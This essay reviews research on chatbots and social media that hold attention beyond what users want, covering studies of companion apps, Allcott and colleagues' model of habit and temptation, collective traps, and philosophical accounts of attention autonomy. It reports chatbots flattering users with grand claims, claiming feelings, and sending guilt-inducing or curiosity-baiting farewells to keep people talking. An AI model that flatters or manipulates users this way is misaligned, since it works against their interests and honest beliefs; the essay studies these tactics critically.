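OpenAI described this as an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it, but the company had little to gain from inventing a story in which it overruled its own testers. If the account is right, a chatbot can learn to please people against their interests without anyone intending it. The episode is weaker evidence that sycophancy keeps people talking, because OpenAI did not report whether people talked to the sycophantic version for longer, and someone can give a reply a thumbs-up without wanting to continue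 the conversation.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be closer to people's considered preferences, but the change isn't a complete remedy, since someone who has grown attached to a flattering chatbot may report being very satisfied with it for months.

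### Replies that invite another reply

Moore and colleagues analyzed chatbot conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features, then checked a sample of the labels by hand.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, a broad category that includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. A narrower category is more worrying: in 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

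A sentence like that gives the user a reason to keep talking and a belief about themselves that is very likely false. The complaint about the forty clips was only about attention. Attention and belief are harder to separate with a chatbot, because the words that hold the user's attention can also be a claim about the world.

A milder technique is to end a reply with a question, so that the user seems to owe an answer when the conversation could have stopped. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it over a month, without at first telling them that it followed a set strategy in each conversation. When Day kept asking people to say more about their feelings, some felt "pushed". When it announced that it was bored and changed the subject, they felt that it was taking over. The study examined who seemed to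 be in control, not how long people stayed. Follow-up questions are often just what someone needs, as when a doctor asks them, but a doctor stops after learning enough, and a companion chatbot has no comparable stopping point.

Chatbots make it socially harder to leave a conversation when they claim to have feelings. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 21.2% of chatbot messages implied that the chatbot was conscious or had emotions. A user who even half believes this may feel that closing the app means abandoning someone.

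Memory makes chatbots more useful, because people don't have to explain their situation every time. It also makes a chatbot harder to give up, much as a 200-day streak makes an app harder to give up. Some users in the chat logs worked out rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one session to the next. In 2025, Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together", in a message quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Somebody at the company presumably approved that wording, so it is better evidence of intent than anything a chatbot generates by itself.

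### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye gives the chatbot a chance to respond before the user leaves, whereas a viewer who is tired of a feed just puts the phone down.

The researchers ran 200 short conversations on each of the six apps to find out how companion apps use that chance. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's answer was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. They counted such answers in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run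 by a public benefit corporation.

De Freitas and colleagues do not know where these answers come from. They could result from training, from developers' instructions, or from something nobody planned. The test used popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous lover will presumably protest when the user leaves. Chai, the company known to have trained for conversation length, had the lowest rate of the five, which fits poorly with any simple explanation based on engagement training. The two studies are two years apart, though, so the comparison is loose. Flourish does show that a companion chatbot can let users leave without trying to keep them.

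De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such answers keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Average further seconds | Average further messages |
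|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 | 1.59 |
| A promise of "one more thing" before the user goes | 98 | 3.60 |

All five messages kept people chatting significantly longer than the plain farewell did. The largest increase in messages was more than tenfold, but it came to only about three and a half messages and 80 seconds. The test's design accounts for part of that, because the companion promised one more thing without saying what it was, and anyone who wanted to know had to write back.

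For the dispute over attention, why people stayed matters more than how long they stayed. Curiosity explained the effect when the companion promised one more thing, while anger led people to write more in response to all five messages, often to tell the companion off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one participant who had already said goodbye and told the companion to take care of itself after it begged them to stay.

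This is some of the best evidence that a design can keep people talking after they mean to leave. The setting weakens it, since the experimenters told participants to say goodbye, and some may have had nothing better to do. A second experiment, this time with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, repeated the test with the promise of one more thing and got the same result whether the earlier conversation had lasted five minutes or fifteen. People expected no more enjoyment than after a plain farewell, but they were clearly more curious.

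In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The farewell in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm raised the average from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people talking longest, did not raise it. So competition for customers may well push companies to drop the clumsy tactics but keep the most effective one.

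### Romance and long conversations

Moore and colleagues also counted how many messages followed each message in the logs before the conversation ended. When either side had expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as when neither had. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations.

Romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, but this doesn't establish that romance keeps people talking, partly because Moore and colleagues adjusted for how far through its conversation each message came. Halfway through a conversation of 14 messages, the median length, 7 remain, and halfway through one of 140, 70 remain. With position held fixed, a longer remainder mostly means a longer conversation, so the comparison can't establish whether the romance or the length came first.

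Romance and long conversations could go together for ordinary reasons. Someone who wants an evening of romantic role-play already plans to talk for longer than someone who wants a recipe. Users also often expressed romantic interest first, after which the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to do so within its next three messages. These findings come from 19 people chosen because things had gone wrong for them, so they can't show how romance affects the far larger number of users for whom nothing went wrong. An experiment could test whether romance prolongs conversations by assigning some users a companion that returns affection and others one that gently declines it, similar to the experiment De Freitas and colleagues ran on farewells.

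### Dependence and addiction

Some people say outright that they are addicted to chatbots. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments about addictive chatbot use from 14 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and sorted them into three types. Escapist Roleplay is absorption in fictional worlds, Pseudosocial Companion is attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and Epistemic Rabbit Hole is compulsive asking and learning. People in all three groups were drawn by getting exactly what they wanted with very little effort, which the researchers call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. The third type matters for the argument about design because it shows that a chatbot can have the same hold on someone just by being very good at answering questions, without romance, begging or any pretence of feeling.

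The posts describe symptoms found in research on other addictions, such as conflict with the rest of life and relapse after trying to stop. They do not show how common the problem is, since the researchers sought out people who complained of it. Critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a real condition, because there is little evidence so far that it seriously harms people's daily functioning. But use can be unwanted without being an illness, as when someone keeps deleting an app and reinstalling it.

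### Loneliness and well-being

It is hard to tell whether heavy use makes people worse off, because lonely people have more reason to talk to chatbots. Suppose Ann scores 3 on a loneliness scale, talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes a day and ends the month at 2.8. Ben starts at 2, talks for five minutes a day and stays at 2. The chatbot helped Ann and had no effect on Ben, yet a survey at the end of the month would show that the heavier user was lonelier. This pattern may be common. *Disrupted Companionship (2026)* cites a study in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, and that kind of use was associated with lower well-being.

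The largest trial here comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

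People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The coefficients on daily time were 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale, −0.05 for socialising on a scale from 0 to 5, and 0.10 for emotional dependence on a five-point scale. These figures adjust for differences in people's scores at the start, but not for events during the study. For example, someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but people chose how long to talk, so the results for time are only correlations.

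On average, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks. But every group had a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

The trial can show the effect of the chatbot's design. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Speech takes longer than reading, so it is fairer to compare the two voices, and the expressive one increased use by about 11%. Yet after adjusting for time, people with the expressive voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The adjustment makes this result a little harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, the trial doesn't support the assumption that whatever makes a chatbot more engaging also makes people more dependent on it. Average use was also low, at a little over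 five minutes a day, so we can infer little about someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users at the end, and they had come to use chatbots more for companionship. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being, but it had a small indirect one, because people who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being. Through this indirect link, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start were later 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being.

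Zhang and colleagues trace most of the difference to time spent with other people. At the second survey, people one standard deviation higher in intensity of chatbot use were 0.17 lower in face-to-face time, and each standard deviation of face-to-face time went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between chatbot use and well-being of roughly −0.02. The researchers think chatbots displace human company. But they measured face-to-face time only at the second survey, and the other figures in this calculation also come from that survey, so people may instead have turned to chatbots after their friends drifted away. Nearly two-thirds of the original group were also missing by then. The researchers corrected for this as far as they could, but they can't know how the missing people would have answered. For now, the study provides better evidence that chatbot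 habits last than that they do much damage.

Other experiments found no harm, or some benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. This design avoids the problem with Ann and Ben because the participants didn't choose their activity. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, though those who saw it as more humanlike did report that it affected their relationships more, for better or worse. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a follow-up four weeks after the trial ended, which found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive by nature, but people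 who sign up for a paid study and are assigned Replika at random are not the people most likely to become attached to it.

There is fairly good evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier project led by De Freitas, people talked to a companion every day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 points just before a conversation and about 7.6 points less just after, and the chatbot helped more than they had expected. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to attached users, cites a recent study in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as much as human contact did. These results don't contradict the longer studies, because someone can feel better after each chat and still see fewer friends by the end of the year. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes the research similarly, saying that chatbots offer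 isolated people relief in the moment but that heavy, dependent use risks crowding out human contact, particularly for those who have little of it.

The people Vecchione and colleagues followed knew about that risk. They valued being listened to at any hour without being judged, and several had turned to a chatbot after losing a therapist or finding that they couldn't afford one. Few had planned to use chatbots this way. They began with emails and schoolwork and moved on to their private lives so gradually that one noticed only when a conversation became upsetting. Many worried about depending on the chatbot but kept using it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the participants' alternatives had low value, which makes a long conversation with a chatbot a sensible choice, though not the one they would have liked. One participant, who relied on a chatbot to talk through difficult feelings,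 wished for a person to talk to instead.

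## How much social media use is unwanted

The time people spend on an app does not show how much of that time they wanted to spend there, so one way to find out is to ask them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) surveyed about 2,000 American adults about their phone use over the past three weeks. Of these, 42% said they had used their phones the right amount, 0.5% said too little, and the rest said too much, and on average they wanted to cut their use by about a third. But such answers are easy to give, and people may say they spend too long on their phones because it is a common thing to say. The researchers therefore looked for something people would do only if they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

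### Habit, temptation and the price of a limit

Their model combines two forces. One is habit, in the sense that using an app today raises the demand for it tomorrow. If *x* is the time someone spends on the apps in one period and *s* is the stock of past use they bring into it, the stock changes like this:

*s* (next period) = *ρ* × (*s* + *x*)

The parameter *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much past use carries over, and *ζ* sets how much the stock of past use adds to the value of an hour on the apps now. Habit in this sense can be harmless, because someone who has spent a year finding good accounts to follow will also get more out of the next hour.

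The other force is temptation, *γ*. When people plan tomorrow evening, they value an hour on the apps at what they expect to get from it, but when the evening comes, they act as if each hour were worth *γ* dollars more. The effect is similar to that of present bias, economists' usual term for giving extra weight to what is available now. If *γ* is zero, people do what they would have chosen in advance.

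People may or may not see this coming. The model therefore has a separate parameter for the temptation they expect, written *γ̃*, which equals *γ* for someone who knows their own weakness exactly and zero for someone who is wholly naive about it. A last parameter, *α*, measures projection bias, which here means choosing as if today's use had no effect on tomorrow's habits. At *α* = 1 people ignore that effect completely, and the time they spend is

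*x* = (*ζs* + *ξ* − *p* + *γ*) / (−*η*)

where *ξ* is the appeal of the apps apart from habit, *p* is the price of an hour (normally zero), and *η*, a negative number, is how fast the value of another hour falls as the hours mount up.

Suppose someone offers to block Instagram on a person's phone after thirty minutes a day. A person who expects no temptation has no reason to pay, because the block can only stop them from doing something they will want to do. A person who expects to be tempted may well pay to make themselves stick to their plan. Paying for the block is therefore evidence that *γ̃* is above zero. Refusing to pay is much weaker evidence that a person won't be tempted, because someone who is naive about temptation also sees no need for the block.

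### The experiment

Allcott and colleagues recruited people in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time, and the final sample included 1,933 of them. They were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults in general. The study tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a combined 153 minutes a day. That total includes some time not spent on social media, since people also use browsers to read the news and pay bills.

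A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps during one three-week period. They learned of the offer three weeks before the period began.

| Three-week period | Effect of the payment on daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payment began | −5 minutes |
| While the payment applied | −56 minutes |
| The first three weeks after it ended | −19 minutes |
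| The next three weeks | −12 minutes |

The fall of 56 minutes, or 39%, is large for such a small payment, and it implies that people valued much of their time on these apps at less than $2.50 an hour. The last two rows are the evidence for habit, because people were still using the apps less after the payments stopped. They had predicted this when asked, yet they hardly cut back before the payments began, even though doing so would have made the paid weeks easier. Their early response was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully account for their habits.

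Separately, 60% of participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on the version, people could extend the limit immediately, after a delay of up to twenty minutes, or not at all. Nobody had to set a limit, but 89% set one strict enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had one more than three weeks after the last survey. The limits were strict enough to cut use by 53 minutes a day, but people often extended them, so use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

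People gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, and 58% were willing to give up at least some money. Participants who had neither the tool nor the payment foresaw most of the temptation, but they still underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent totals.

### From 22 minutes to a third of all use

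The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The limit tool reduced use by about half that much, and the rest of the estimate comes from the model.

The payment shows how sensitive people are to price. If $2.50 an hour cuts daily use by 56 minutes, the value of another hour must fall by about $2.68 for each hour already spent. The limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks. Allcott and colleagues assume that it removed temptation entirely, which gives

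*γ* = 2.68 × (24.3 / 60) ≈ $1.09 an hour

A tax of $1.09 an hour would therefore bring people down to the amount they would have chosen in advance.

Habit then enlarges the effect. The way the payment's effect faded implies that a minute a day less in one period leads to 0.34 minutes less in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in all. If temptation disappeared for good, the first 24.3 minutes saved would weaken the habit, the weaker habit would save more minutes, and so on until use settled at a new level:

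total reduction = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of 153 minutes.

One of the study's results casts some doubt on the second half of this figure. If habits weaken as the model assumes, the effect of the limit tool should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. However, people kept extending their limits, so the tool is unlikely to have removed all temptation, and the starting figure of 24.3 minutes is probably too low. Between a sixth and a third of these participants' use seems a fair estimate of what they would not have chosen in advance. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and a tool left in a settings menu would presumably reduce use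 less.

Individuals differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by the same economists (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), attributes less than ten minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief puts the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for the whole country, which is less than even the low estimates of what Americans gain from a single platform, $50 billion a year. The data predate the spread of short-form video, so the experiment hardly covered it.

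### When everyone would rather leave together

In the self-control model, what a person wants now conflicts with what they will want later. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found a kind of unwanted use that could exist even if everyone had perfect self-control.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions, with real money at stake. The first was how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The second was the same, except that the other participants at the student's university would also be offered money to leave. The third was how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants at their university deactivate, including themselves.

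| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| To leave when others have had the same offer | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| To have everyone leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure (first row), TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user. But the same users would pay an average of $24 to be rid of it if everyone else were rid of it too. 60% of them put a negative value on its existence, as did 46% of Instagram users for Instagram.

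The two answers are consistent because quitting while others stay is different from nobody having the platform. If a campus without TikTok has a value of zero, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user, and quitting alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. The average student therefore does better by staying while others do, but would be better off if TikTok were gone. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that many people dislike.

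People are reluctant to leave a platform on their own mostly because they fear missing out. In a follow-up brief, *Product market traps in social media* by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), 76% of the Instagram users who were asked why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist gave this as their main reason, as did 40% of the TikTok users. Students who did not use the platforms wanted them gone even more. Unlike a factory's neighbours, who can't escape its smoke by polluting too, a student who feels left out by Instagram can join it. *Non-User Externalities*, by Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues, treats this difference as central. Joining relieves the student but makes things slightly worse for those who still don't use the platform.

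A screen-time limit would not help someone in this position, because they are already following a sensible plan, which is to stay as long as their friends are there. They need an agreement with other people. Allcott and colleagues describe an American pledge, Wait Until 8th, in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. It takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone.

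There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who are willing to quit for a month may like the platforms less than others do. Students also put the chance of the campus-wide Instagram shutdown happening at about 45%, though those who thought it more likely were more eager for it. Some might favor a shutdown because they dislike large technology companies or seeing other people stare at their phones, so the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, and people clearly wanted those to exist. Only 33% of TikTok users said outright that they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than would pay for a month's shutdown, perhaps because some people want a month off but don't want the app gone for good.

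Temptation and the trap can reinforce each other. Someone who scrolls longer than they meant to also posts and replies more, so their friends miss more if they stay off the platform.

### What happens when people stop

People feel slightly better when they stay off social media, as might be expected if much of their use is unwanted. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers worked with Meta to study 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest to stay off for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result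 was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes tested. Either effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

The experiment provides little evidence about life with less scrolling, because most of the scrolling continued elsewhere. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes on their phones, and people who left Instagram didn't significantly reduce their total phone time. They also left while their friends stayed, which is the worst position to be in according to the students' valuations. The benefit of leaving was small under these conditions, but it could be larger if friends left together.

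It is odd that people benefit at all from leaving social media on their own if they demand around $50 to do it. The World Happiness Report (2026) describes a study in which people were happier during a month without Facebook but still asked for a significant sum to stay off it for another. They may have been hooked or have overestimated what they would miss. They may also have wanted things from Facebook other than a good mood, such as news of a cousin's illness. Mood scores and prices measure different things, and neither quite measures what a person would choose on reflection.

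More recent trials have tested whether people can cut down at all. In research reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, a team led by the psychologist Andrea Howard asked young adults to limit social media to thirty minutes a day for three weeks. Of 346 people with a time limit, only 10% kept to it for even one week. In a further study with a sixty-minute limit and daily reminders, two people met the target every day. Well-being did not improve in any of the studies, which is unsurprising given that use barely changed. The failure to cut down is hard to interpret, because some participants presumably tried and could not, while others did not care to try. Limits did have an effect in *Digital Addiction*, where people chose their own and the phone enforced them.

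*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* found much larger reductions without setting any limit. When 269 teenagers opened a social media app, their phones asked them to reflect, asked them to plan how long they would stay, or made them wait briefly, depending on their group. Compared with the two weeks before, planning cut daily use by 34% and waiting by 38%, while reflection made no significant difference. The teenagers tried to open the apps less often and more often gave up before the app opened, but they stayed longer once inside. Their well-being did not decline. Every group got some kind of prompt, so the study can't directly show how use would have changed without one. But if use had been falling anyway, it should also have fallen in the reflection group.

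Other recent studies are weaker. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* offered young adults an optional week off social media, and the participants' mental health improved. Several psychologists quoted in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) objected that the result was open to bias because the study had no randomly assigned control group. DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes a British government study of 309 families that tested a fifteen-minute daily limit, an overnight curfew and the removal of apps. In interviews, teenagers reported better sleep and family life, but DSIT cautions in *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) that such interviews cannot establish what caused the improvement.

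### Addiction or habit

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, and by that definition their participants were on average addicted. Clinicians usually require more, including tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), withdrawal symptoms and continued use despite harm. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists social media addiction. The DSM-5 does list gambling disorder, and the ICD-11 lists gaming disorder, so the dispute isn't over whether a behaviour can be addictive without a drug.

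Researchers have no agreed criteria for addiction, so they rely on questionnaires about how often people use their phone for longer than intended, feel anxious without it or lose sleep over it. The share of people counted as addicted depends heavily on the cutoff they choose. In the *Digital Addiction* sample, 84% of people often or always had at least one of the milder signs, such as checking the phone on waking, and 41% often or always had at least one of the more severe signs, such as trying and failing to cut down.

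The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found a far lower number when they measured risk of addiction instead of single signs. They surveyed 380 American Instagram users, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Of these, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2%, or about eight people, had symptoms that put them at risk. Anderson and Wood think the news may be partly responsible for this gap. They found 4,383 American articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". In a second study, with 824 users, those they prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more.

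It is less clear that the 18% were mistaken. A person may "somewhat agree" to being addicted to Instagram, much as people call themselves addicted to chocolate, without claiming any symptoms. Two psychologists comment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). Natalia Martín-María notes that the participants were 44 on average and that people with substance addictions may take a long time to recognise the problem, or never do. Esther Rincón reports seeing very serious cases in clinical practice, and considerable school failure and family trouble among young patients, whom a survey of adults would miss.

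Anderson and Wood attribute most heavy use to habit. Psychologists use the word more narrowly than economists do, for an action that a familiar cue sets off with little thought. For example, someone steps into a lift and finds their phone already in their hand. They felt no craving, and if they had left the phone at home, they would have looked at the floor numbers instead. For Rincón too, scrolling in bed every night is a habit, but it has become a need if a night without it leaves the person restless or irritable. *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* describes a gradual shift from habit to need, as habitual users start relying on the app to manage stress.

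The Danish results fit habit well, since a short wait before access would not deter many people with a strong craving. The American participants' willingness to give up an hour of use for $2.50 also fits habit, although smokers, who do have cravings, also cut down when cigarettes become more expensive. But Allcott and colleagues point out that a brief delay would work equally well against a temptation that is strong and fades fast. Trials could better distinguish habit from craving if they measured how people feel while they are denied access, as well as whether they return. Whichever explanation is right, the time is unwanted for someone who meant to go to sleep.

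### Whether the design is responsible

When people use social media more than they planned, that does not show that ranking, autoplay or any other feature of the apps was the cause, although a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 over the design of Instagram and YouTube. People also eat too much and go to bed too late, and did so before there were feeds. In the limits they set for themselves in *Digital Addiction*, participants restricted Facebook most, by 20 minutes a day, but web browsers came next, at 10 minutes, ahead of YouTube and Instagram. A browser has no ranked feed of its own, though many of the sites people visit with it do.

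To find out what a design does, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same, as in the experiment that switched off autoplay on Netflix. They also have to distinguish a feature that overrides people's plans from one that simply makes the app better. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future.

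An experiment could test for this by randomising both the feature and a tool for setting limits. Suppose autoplay adds 20 minutes a day to people's viewing, and the limit tool cuts viewing by 12 minutes among people without autoplay and by 30 minutes among people with it. Then 18 of the 20 extra minutes disappear when people can set limits beforehand, which is good evidence that autoplay kept people watching longer than they had planned. If the tool cut viewing by 12 minutes in both groups, the extra time would look like time people were happy to spend. Asking people what they would pay to have autoplay off next month would help check the result. The companies already test features on randomly chosen users, so researchers with access to their systems would mainly need to add the questions about what people want in advance.

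An experiment that changes a feature for scattered individuals would miss most of its effect if the feature works through other people. Bursztyn and colleagues observe that a company can gain by making it more unpleasant not to use its product. They give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles so that everyone in the conversation can see who lacks an iPhone. To measure the effect of such a feature, researchers would have to change it for whole schools or campuses, compare those with others, and survey people who don't use the product as well as those who do.

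Neither kind of experiment could establish that anyone was wronged. If a baker starts selling warm croissants outside a railway station, *γ* rises for every commuter who had planned to skip breakfast. A trial with randomly chosen stations could prove this, but few of those commuters would say the baker had wronged them.

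## Whether taking attention differs from changing beliefs

If the baker wrongs nobody, a feed that wrongs people by keeping them up past bedtime must do something worse than upset their plans. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and five cases make their answers easier to compare.

- A smoke alarm wakes someone at three in the morning because a towel is smouldering on the stove.
- An absorbing novel holds a reader who opened it hoping to get lost in it.
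- A truthful feed goes on playing past the time when the viewer meant to stop.
- A false news story convinces a reader, in under a minute, that the local hospital is closing.
- A companion chatbot pleads with a user who has said goodbye, and tells them it will be lonely.

A smoke alarm takes attention far more forcefully than a social media feed does, yet people don't mind. A false story can take hardly any attention and still harm readers by changing what they believe. An account of what is wrong with attention capture should explain both facts.

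### Attention as something people direct

If capturing attention is a distinct kind of intrusion, feeds and chatbots can wrong people without changing their beliefs. The case for this view starts with what people need attention for. In *Stand out of our Light*, Williams sorts the harms of distraction by how far they reach, into three levels named after lights. The spotlight guides what a person does in the moment, the starlight guides the pursuit of higher goals over time, and the daylight is the basic capacities people need to run their lives. One late night with a feed affects only the spotlight. After a year of them, the viewer may also have failed to become the patient parent or competent pianist they wanted to be. Loss of daylight would be the most serious harm, because it damages reflection and self-regulation, and people who have lost some of those capacities may not notice.

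There is less evidence for claims of more serious harm. Allcott and colleagues showed experimentally that people use apps for longer than they planned, but did not test whether the apps weaken people's ability to make plans.

In *Autonomy of attention*, the philosopher Kaisa Kärki argues that people who spend far too long on their phones against their own goals have agency of attention but lack autonomy of attention. They have agency because they keep making small decisions about what to tap. They would have autonomy if their second-order desires (desires about which desires to act on) effectively intervened in those decisions. Like someone with agency, a person with autonomy asks what they are paying attention to, but they also ask what would be important to pay attention to.

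Kärki describes an extreme case, the "attention wanton", who attends to whatever promises the most pleasure and never asks whether it deserves attention. Anyone who controls the rewards can steer such a person without force or lies. Nobody is like this all the time, but the description fits fairly well for a viewer around the thirtieth clip, who chose each clip without ever deciding to watch thirty.

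Freedom of attention is also distinct. Kärki defines it as the possibility of holding or switching focus without getting stuck on something against one's will, and without forced or manipulated distraction. People who work in a jail with constant disruption may know exactly what deserves their attention but be unable to focus on it.

None of this means that people should always be in control. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that people who cannot stop their own mental activity are not autonomous in any interesting sense. Kärki objects that people often choose to give up control for a while, as when they brainstorm or let their minds wander. The reader who hoped to get lost in a novel may be unable to stop for an hour, but that is what they wanted. Distraction can even make people freer, as when a noise from the street releases someone from a worry they have been going over all evening.

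Williams and Kärki together supply most of an argument that capturing attention is a separate wrong from changing beliefs. People can live by their own aims only if they can direct their attention by those aims. A feed can stop them from doing so even if every clip it shows is true. Anyone who deliberately does this to a person for their own purposes, without that person's agreement, wrongs them. So the people who run a feed can wrong a viewer without changing any of the viewer's beliefs.

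Kärki's argument depends mostly on the claim that deliberately taking control of someone's attention is wrong, but Kärki gives no general argument for that claim. On Kärki's account, people can lose freedom of attention without anyone being responsible, as when a disruptive thought keeps coming back. Kärki also classes many of the deliberate cases as manipulation, meaning deliberate influence that bypasses a person's own decisions. A critic could therefore agree with Kärki about what the viewer lost but deny that taking it was a new kind of wrong.

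If the argument works, the feed and the chatbot are both wrong, and the chatbot more clearly, because its user has already decided to leave. The argument doesn't show that the false story is wrong, though it may be wrong for other reasons. The smoke alarm completely overrides the sleeper's control, but it helps the sleeper stay alive, which the sleeper certainly wants.

Novels are a harder case, because a reader who stays up too late has lost control just as the feed's viewer has. The novelist may even have ended every chapter on a cliffhanger to bring that about. Anyone who blames the feed's operator but not the novelist needs a reason other than loss of control.

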